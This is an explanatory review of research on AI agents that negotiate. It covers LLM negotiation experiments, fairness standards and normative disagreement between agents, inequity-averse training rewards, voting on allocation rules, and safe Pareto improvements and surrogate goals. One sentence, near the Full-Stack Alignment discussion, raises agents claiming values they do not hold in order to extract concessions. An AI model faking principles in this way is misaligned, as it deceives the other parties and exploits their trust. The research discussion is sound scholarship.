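Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held the largest of these trials, a negotiation competition between AI agents, which they describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

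Agents with warm instructions, which stressed friendliness and empathy, reached agreement more often than colder agents but got less from the deals they made. Agents with dominant instructions got more from their deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where the sides could trade a concession on one issue for one on another, warm agents still earned more overall because they avoided more breakdowns. The competitors chose their own instructions, so warm agents may have differed from the others in other ways. GPT-4o-mini is also now an old model.

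### Advisers, coaches and delegates

People who use an AI in a negotiation can make the final decision themselves or leave it to the AI. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three roles for Gemini 2.5 Flash: an adviser that suggested a move, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate that acted without asking. The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knew the others' values.

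People who trade without help in this game tend to swap one chip for one chip, which looks fair but can rule out trades that benefit both players. Suppose a red chip is worth 20 cents to Ada and 30 to Ben, and a green chip is worth 60 cents to her and 50 to him. If she gives him one red chip for one green, he loses 20 cents. If she gives him two red chips for one green, she gains 20 cents and he gains 10. As with Nydegger and Owen's poker chips, equal numbers of chips don't reliably give equal gains.

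When asked which arrangement they would choose for another game, 44 per cent of participants picked the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate and 15 per cent the coach, while the rest wanted no AI. Yet only groups with access to delegates did significantly better than earlier groups without AI. The earlier groups achieved 54 per cent of the possible gains, and access to delegates added about 8 percentage points. This evidence is weak because the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (*p* = 0.10), and the groups without AI came from a separate experiment.

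Zhu and colleagues argue that people with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored good suggestions and went back to cautious trades. Time pressure probably contributed, since players had 60 seconds per turn and the model took about 10 seconds to answer. The delegates did not seem to exploit people who traded for themselves. Those people gained about 22 per cent more in games with delegates, apparently because they had better offers to accept.

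### A market with unequal agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted it to bargain. After that, the employees had no further say. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out, making four in total. In two of the four, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less. The median price was 12 dollars. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for 65 dollars when Opus sold it and for 38 dollars when Haiku did.

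The employees hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. A price can look fair to someone who doesn't know what a better agent would have obtained, so such ratings are weak evidence of who gained more.

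Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers allowed for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for from the start. In the 65-dollar sale, the seller's agent suggested about 75 dollars, the buyer's agent suggested 55, and the seller's agent then proposed splitting the difference. The midpoint is an obvious place to settle, as Schelling would have predicted, but it depends on the opening offers. If the buyer's agent had started 20 dollars lower, at 35, the midpoint would have fallen by 10 dollars to 55, so an agent that always splits the difference loses half of any amount by which the other side exaggerates its opening offer.

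### What an even split shows

A model that offers half may have a stable preference for equal shares. It may instead be reproducing its training text, which probably includes many descriptions of these experiments and the even splits people make in them. Or it may tend to give way to others, perhaps because companies train models to be helpful. These three explanations predict different behaviour in other situations.

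| Why the model offers half | If someone offers it very little | In a game it has seldom read about |
|---|---|---|
| It prefers equal shares | It refuses | It still favours equal shares |
| It repeats a familiar answer | It does what people usually do in such stories | It has no particular reason to share |
| It gives way easily | It accepts | It gives more to whoever demands more |

The small model Gemma-7B fits the last explanation best. Corazzini and colleagues found that it offered between 46 and 48 per cent in the ultimatum game but accepted almost any positive offer. They estimated its α (aversion to having less than the other player) at 0.45 and its β (aversion to having more) at 0.54, whereas in people α is usually the larger of the two. The estimate of α is doubtful, because under the inequity-aversion formula a player with that value would refuse an offer of 1 or 2 out of 10. If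 the model accepted such offers, its α must have been lower, which makes it look even more like a player that concedes.

The three models that Abels and colleagues tested fit the second explanation better. They valued the other player's money as much as their own in standard tests but hardly at all in the games, and showed almost no concern about inequality in either. The four models in the punishment study gave up points to punish even slightly uneven splits, so they can't simply have been giving way. Either of the other explanations could account for the punishment.

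The studies tested different models, and none put a single model through all the tests in the table. A more direct test would have one current model play both roles in the ultimatum game, then play an unfamiliar game with the same payoffs, and then bargain against someone who exaggerates. It should also vary the wording of the instructions, since one word halved what Llama gave away.

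## Choosing a fairness standard for AI agents that bargain

A company that makes a bargaining agent can give it a fairness rule, have it learn what its *principal* (the person or organisation it bargains for) wants, or let it adapt to the other side, rather than accept whatever habits the model picked up in training. But other companies may choose differently, and two agents with different standards can fail to agree and end up with nothing, even if both standards are reasonable.

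### Two fair agents and no deal

Suppose Wanda and Yusuf each have an agent that books meetings. A meeting on Monday is worth 4 to Wanda and 1 to Yusuf, and a meeting on Tuesday is worth 2 to each. If the agents book different days, no meeting happens and both get 0. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied a game with these payoffs and expressed each fairness standard as a *welfare function*, a formula that scores outcomes for the group.

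| Welfare function | Monday (4, 1) | Tuesday (2, 2) | Coin toss (3, 1.5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | Monday |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Tuesday |
| Product | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Coin toss |

If Wanda's agent maximises the sum of the two people's payoffs and Yusuf's maximises the smaller payoff, one books Monday, the other Tuesday, and both people get nothing. Neither agent is trying to cheat, since neither can gain from a mismatch. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*, a conflict between parties who each want a fair agreement but use different fairness standards.

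Welfare functions settle some conflicts. If the two days were worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), a coin toss would be acceptable under every welfare function that treats the players alike. If they were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player would prefer the second day, but no such function would rank it higher. Cases are difficult when the options are unequal in different ways and there is a decent argument for each.

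### Agents that learned separately

To see how often this happens, Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents and then matched agents from different pairs, as would happen if two companies built them. They used two learning methods. In LOLA, an agent adjusts its behaviour based partly on how the change will affect what the other agent learns next. In the other method, a form of tit-for-tat, the agent learns one way of playing that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that hurts the other player, and it switches to the harmful one when the other player seems to cheat.

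In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, agents from different pairs cooperated well. In the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), LOLA agents settled on different agreements in different training runs and often failed to coordinate with agents from another run. So companies that train their agents separately can create normative disagreement without choosing a fairness standard.

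A second bargaining game was played on a grid. Some coins could be collected only if both players stepped on them together, and these shared coins benefited one player more than the other. Each player could also collect coins of their own colour without the other's help. The sum of the players' payoffs is largest if they always take the shared coins. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the player who gains less also takes a coin of her own colour now and then. The table gives results for the tit-for-tat agents, where 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two standards and 0 is a complete breakdown.

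| First player's standard | Second player: sum | Second player: less inequality | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score of 0.12 probably arose because the second player took coins that her own standard allowed, and the first player punished this as cheating. The agents marked "either" are *norm-adaptive*. Each starts with one standard from a list and picks again at random if the other player seems to follow a different standard on the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits no standard on the list. Making the second player adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first player adaptive raised it to 0.91. In the simpler game, the players failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

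These were small neural networks that knew each other's payoffs exactly and used lists their designers had written. Language models can talk to each other, and they learned from much the same text, so they may disagree less. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) compared negotiations between copies of one model with those between different models. When the two sides' goals conflicted most, every mixed pair did better than two copies of the stronger model in that pair. Separate training therefore doesn't always cause failure, though these models weren't told to follow conflicting standards.

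Agents can agree easily and still make poor deals. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that only about 8 per cent of the deals made by Claude and by GPT-5.4 were both efficient and reasonably even.

### The price of being flexible

An adaptive agent does well against a stubborn one only by giving in. If both agents can use either standard and keep choosing at random until they match, they are equally likely to settle on Monday or Tuesday. Wanda then averages 3 and Yusuf 1.5, ignoring the rounds they lose along the way. Their designers therefore face this choice, with Wanda's payoff first:

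| | Yusuf's agent insists on Tuesday | Yusuf's agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda's agent insists on Monday | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Wanda's agent is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each designer would like to build a stubborn agent if the other builds a flexible one, but if both build stubborn agents, their customers get nothing. Flexibility reduces the damage from honest disagreement, but it also makes the choice of agent a bargaining problem.

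No algorithm can remove this trade-off completely. If Yusuf's agent ensures that no opponent can gain by departing from Tuesday, Wanda can't get more than 2 against it, whatever her agent does. If Wanda's agent protects Monday in the same way, Yusuf can't get more than 1. When two such agents meet, Wanda gets at most 2 and Yusuf at most 1. Either day would be better for one of them. To do better than this against opponents with different standards, an agent would have to let some of them gain by insisting on their own.

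An agent can test how flexible the other side is before conceding. The agents in *ConventionPlay* (2026) test whether a partner will accept a more valuable convention before they commit to one. They gained 10 to 50 per cent with partners who could adapt and lost at most 5 per cent with partners who couldn't. However, those partners were there to collaborate, whereas a flexible opponent in a bargain has a reason to look rigid.

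Stastny and colleagues hoped that later agents might discuss principles, such as the axioms behind different bargaining rules. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), two language-model agents did something similar, proposing ways to allocate scarce hospital resources and giving moral reasons for them over several rounds. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that agents could make commitments to each other based on their values. It also asks how to stop agents from claiming principles they don't hold. This matters because an agent that defers to sincerely held principles rewards anyone who can fake them.

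### What the agent should learn from its principal

An agent needs to know what Wanda wants before it can represent her. Her instructions, past choices and answers to practice offers are evidence, but they may conflict. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes research in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed than directly. It also cites work in which delegation made people more selfish or more willing to cheat.

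If Wanda tells her agent to refuse anything below 40 dollars but usually accepts 30 herself, we can't tell from this alone which choice reflects her real preference. Her instruction may express a considered view that she finds hard to follow in the moment, or she may not have thought about what refusing would cost her. Her agent should follow the instruction when it is clear and ask her about cases she probably didn't foresee.

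*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents on this kind of arrangement. Two thresholds separate the deals an agent may accept alone, those it has to ask about, and those it must refuse. For example, Cara might let her agent sell her bicycle for 120 dollars or more, have it ask her about offers between 90 and 120, and tell it to refuse anything lower. In 30 per cent of the test situations, the principal tightens the thresholds partway through the negotiation.

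The benchmark takes its standards from American agency law, which requires an agent to be loyal and candid, stay within its authority and keep its principal's secrets. An agent could reach a deal in every negotiation and still break all of these rules.

Principals may also prefer to be asked. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their participants preferred an adviser to a delegate because handing over every decision made them feel less in control. The participants may instead have preferred the adviser because they didn't know how good the delegate was.

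### Whether the agent should be kind for its principal

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains small language models to infer what the other side wants and seek agreements that serve the principal's interests. For a generous principal, it matters whether "interests" means her money or everything she cares about. If Nora's agent includes her altruism in Nash's rule, she loses an eighth of the money through double counting. Her agent should therefore normally follow Chang's suggestion and leave any gifts for her to make.

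An agent may make a deal its user wouldn't want if the user has no chance to state her preferences. Suppose Nora wants to hire a cleaner and would rather not pay less than 20 dollars an hour. If her agent gets the cleaner to accept 14, it saves her money in a way she wouldn't have chosen, and she may never find out. The designer could let her set 20 dollars as the lowest wage her agent may agree to. The agent would then respect her concern for the cleaner without treating it as a reason to concede on other terms, such as the hours or the notice period.

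Limits of this kind can also protect people who have no part in the negotiation, such as neighbours who would hear the noise.

### Fairness as a goal or as a way of bargaining

A designer can put fairness into what the agent wants or only into how it bargains. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, put it into the goal. They trained agents on a reward that followed Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-aversion formula. Because players earn rewards at different times, the agents compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

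new total = (fading factor × old total) + latest reward.

Groups of five agents collected apples in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the field to clean polluted water. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. Players could also fine each other, in which case the player imposing the fine lost 1 and the target lost 50. Selfish agents did badly in both games.

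Agents that disliked having more than others did well in Cleanup, where two of the five regularly did the cleaning. Disliking having less was more useful in Harvest, where a single agent with this dislike could protect the apples by fining players who took too many, although the group lost a great deal to fines. Delaying the fairness part of the reward removed the benefit, so the fairness part seems to have helped mainly by giving agents an early signal about behaviour that would hurt them later. Hughes and colleagues admit that agents that disliked being ahead were easy to exploit, and cooperation in Cleanup depended on most of the group sharing this dislike.

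The inequity-averse reward works less well when players differ. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) made each apple worth 0.5 to half the players and 1.5 to the rest. With the inequity-averse reward, the low earners fell behind whatever they did and learned to stop moving. With another reward that favoured equality, the low earners attacked the high earners to narrow the gap.

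Among other changes, Demir and colleagues rescaled each agent's total so that 0 is its own lowest so far and 1 is its own highest. They explain why with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner always gets five extra years for an earlier conviction. If he betrays his partner, he serves five years and she serves three, so comparing sentences makes him look like the victim. On the new scales, he scores 1 and she scores 0. Agents trained with all the changes cooperated more and learned to do so faster.

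Like the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, this scoring compares each person's outcome with the best that person could get, and ignores how large that best outcome is. That seems right if the extra years are a fair punishment. But if the low earners get less for each apple because someone discriminates against them, the unfairness doesn't show up in the scores.

*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that training can't reliably make bargaining fair, so a separate part of the system should enforce fairness limits during negotiation. It cites research in which training an agent to maximise its reward destroyed the balance between the two sides. But it also cites a training method that almost restored the balance, so the evidence shows only that training can fail. Enforced limits are easier to check and change than trained behaviour, which is a good reason to use them for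 an agent that bargains for many people. However, they don't protect people affected by the agent's decisions outside negotiation, whereas an agent with fairness among its goals might consider those people.

### Letting people choose the standard

A platform that hosts many agents could avoid normative disagreement by setting one rule for all of them. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people choose such a rule by voting. In their game, four people could contribute coins to a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among them. In the unequal versions, one player started each round with 10 coins and the others with fewer.

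Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and three poor players each contribute both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, and three standard rules would divide it as follows.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

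The third rule rewards the poor players for giving all they had, but the rich player gets back only half of what she put in. In the experiment, rich players under this rule didn't learn to contribute more, which left less for everyone.

Koster and colleagues trained networks to imitate how people played and voted, then had an AI system search for the rule that would win the most votes. It found a rule close to the third one, except that players who contributed less than about half their coins got almost nothing back. When real people voted, this rule won 66 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against the second rule and 54.5 per cent against the third. It also won 63 per cent against human referees who had practised dividing the fund.

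A version trained on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings did worse with real people. It gave most of the money to the three poor players, so the rich one soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off. Data about people therefore helped the system find a popular rule, but a popular rule isn't necessarily fair. The voters knew whether they were rich or poor, and although the rule won 54.5 per cent of the votes, many people wanted another.

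Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tried to remove self-interest instead. In five studies with 2,508 people, participants chose a principle for an AI system, some of them without knowing their own position. Those participants were more likely than the rest to choose a principle that put the worst-off first, and more likely to endorse that choice afterwards.

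Someone with an equal chance of being Wanda or Yusuf would expect 2.5 from Monday and 2 from Tuesday. Harsanyi would therefore have her choose Monday, while Rawls would have her choose Tuesday to protect whoever did worse. Weidinger and colleagues found that concern for fairness explained their participants' choices better than attitudes to risk did, which gives Tuesday some support.

Google DeepMind (2023), where most of these researchers worked, presents the veil of ignorance as a way to find consensus among people with different opinions. The experiments show that it moves people towards one principle, but not that it makes them unanimous. The researchers say in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) that they tested only one situation, in which an AI assistant helped with harvesting, and that people in other cultures might choose differently.

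### Improvements that need no shared standard

Even if Wanda and Yusuf never agree on what is fair, they may be able to use a safe Pareto improvement, like the one that gave Leo and Mona 20 dollars each after a refusal. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The principals change the game so that every outcome is at least as good for both of them as the matching outcome in the old game, without changing either agent's reasons for choosing one action over another. The agents should then play as they would have before.

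Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, extend the idea to people who can pay each other. Applied to Wanda and Yusuf, their method has the agents first name a day on paper. Wanda and Yusuf commit in advance to what they will do after each result. If a unit of payoff is worth a dollar to each of them, they could commit to this:

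| Days the agents name | Old payoffs | New payoffs | What Wanda and Yusuf do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Monday | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | Meet on Monday |
| Both Tuesday | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | Meet on Monday, and Wanda pays Yusuf 1 |
| Different days | 0, 0 | 2, 0 on average | Toss a coin to decide whether to meet on Tuesday, and Yusuf pays Wanda 1 either way |

Wanda's new payoff is always half her old one plus 2, so her agent has the same preferences as before. Yusuf's payoffs haven't changed. Nobody loses, but Wanda gets the whole gain, and payments between them can't change this. Monday already has the largest possible total, so Yusuf's payoff of 1 has to stay the same. His other payoffs are 0 and 2, and any rescaling that keeps the 1 fixed and raises one of them lowers the other.

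Wanda and Yusuf can share the gain by selling the right to it to an outsider before their agents choose. They then always meet on Monday, for a total of 5, and use payments to give each other what the original game would have given them. The buyer gets the remainder, which is 0 if both agents named Monday, 1 if both named Tuesday and 5 if they named different days. A buyer who expects these results 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the time should pay up to 1.40 dollars, so Wanda and Yusuf could each gain 70 cents whatever the agents choose. They have to keep the price hidden until their agents have chosen, or it might affect the choice.

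Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such a sale is possible in almost any game where the players' interests aren't directly opposed, as long as some buyer thinks the remainder might be worth something. The principals still have to agree on which improvement to use. In randomly generated games, payments made improvements larger and more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one. The principals must also be able to enforce their commitments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies agents that are computer programs and can renegotiate whenever their first choices would lead to a wasteful result.

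One principal can use a simpler version alone to deal with threats. Suppose a rival says he will spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Wanda's business unless she leaves the local market. Wanda could give her agent a *surrogate goal*, so that it cares as much about stopping the rival from burning 100 dollars as it does about stopping the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If her agent refuses and he burns the money, Wanda loses nothing.

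Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested surrogate goals with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models in 101 invented scenarios. Simply telling a model about the goal worked poorly. Extra training and a procedure with three separate steps both made the models respond to threats to burn money much as they did to ordinary threats. In the procedure, the model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into an ordinary threat, and answered the translation without seeing the original.

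The extra training also changed the models' choices by about 9 percentage points in situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. With the three steps, the change was 1 to 5 points. These models are old, but the result suggests that designers who want fairness to affect only bargaining should keep it in a separate step.

### What each view advises

Someone who thinks fairness follows from general principles would build a fairness rule into the agent. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) does this for AI systems that act as intermediaries, using Nash's solution as the standard. People can inspect such a rule and hold the company to it. But Monday, Tuesday and the coin toss all follow from respectable principles, so two designers could both take this approach and build agents that never meet.

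On the convention view, the agent should learn how people in its market already divide things. This avoids many pointless disputes, but the agent also copies existing injustice. Smit and Santos, in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, cite research on the rental site Airbnb in which guests with distinctively African American names had a 12 per cent lower acceptance rate. An agent that learned from those hosts would learn to discriminate.

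Smit and Santos also simulated two groups of learning agents that used reputation to decide whom to help. Some rules for judging behaviour within and between the groups led to fair cooperation and others to unfair cooperation. A platform that lets agents rate each other therefore influences which convention they learn, even if its designers don't intend it to.

Under the preference view, the designer finds out what the principal wants, including any concern for fairness, and builds the agent to pursue it. This respects people who care about more than money, but a spiteful landlord would get a spiteful agent. It also doesn't solve Wanda and Yusuf's problem, because their agents could know exactly how much each of them values both days and still have no reason to choose the same day.

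If insisting on fairness is a strategy, the designer should choose a policy that makes exploitation unprofitable and tell other agents about it. The policy could refuse unfair offers at random and use safe Pareto improvements to limit the losses from refusals. This is probably the most useful advice for agents of similar ability that will meet again. It works badly for people who can't tell that they got a poor deal, as happened in Anthropic's market. If a company's agent can safely take advantage of such people, the company needs another reason to prevent it.
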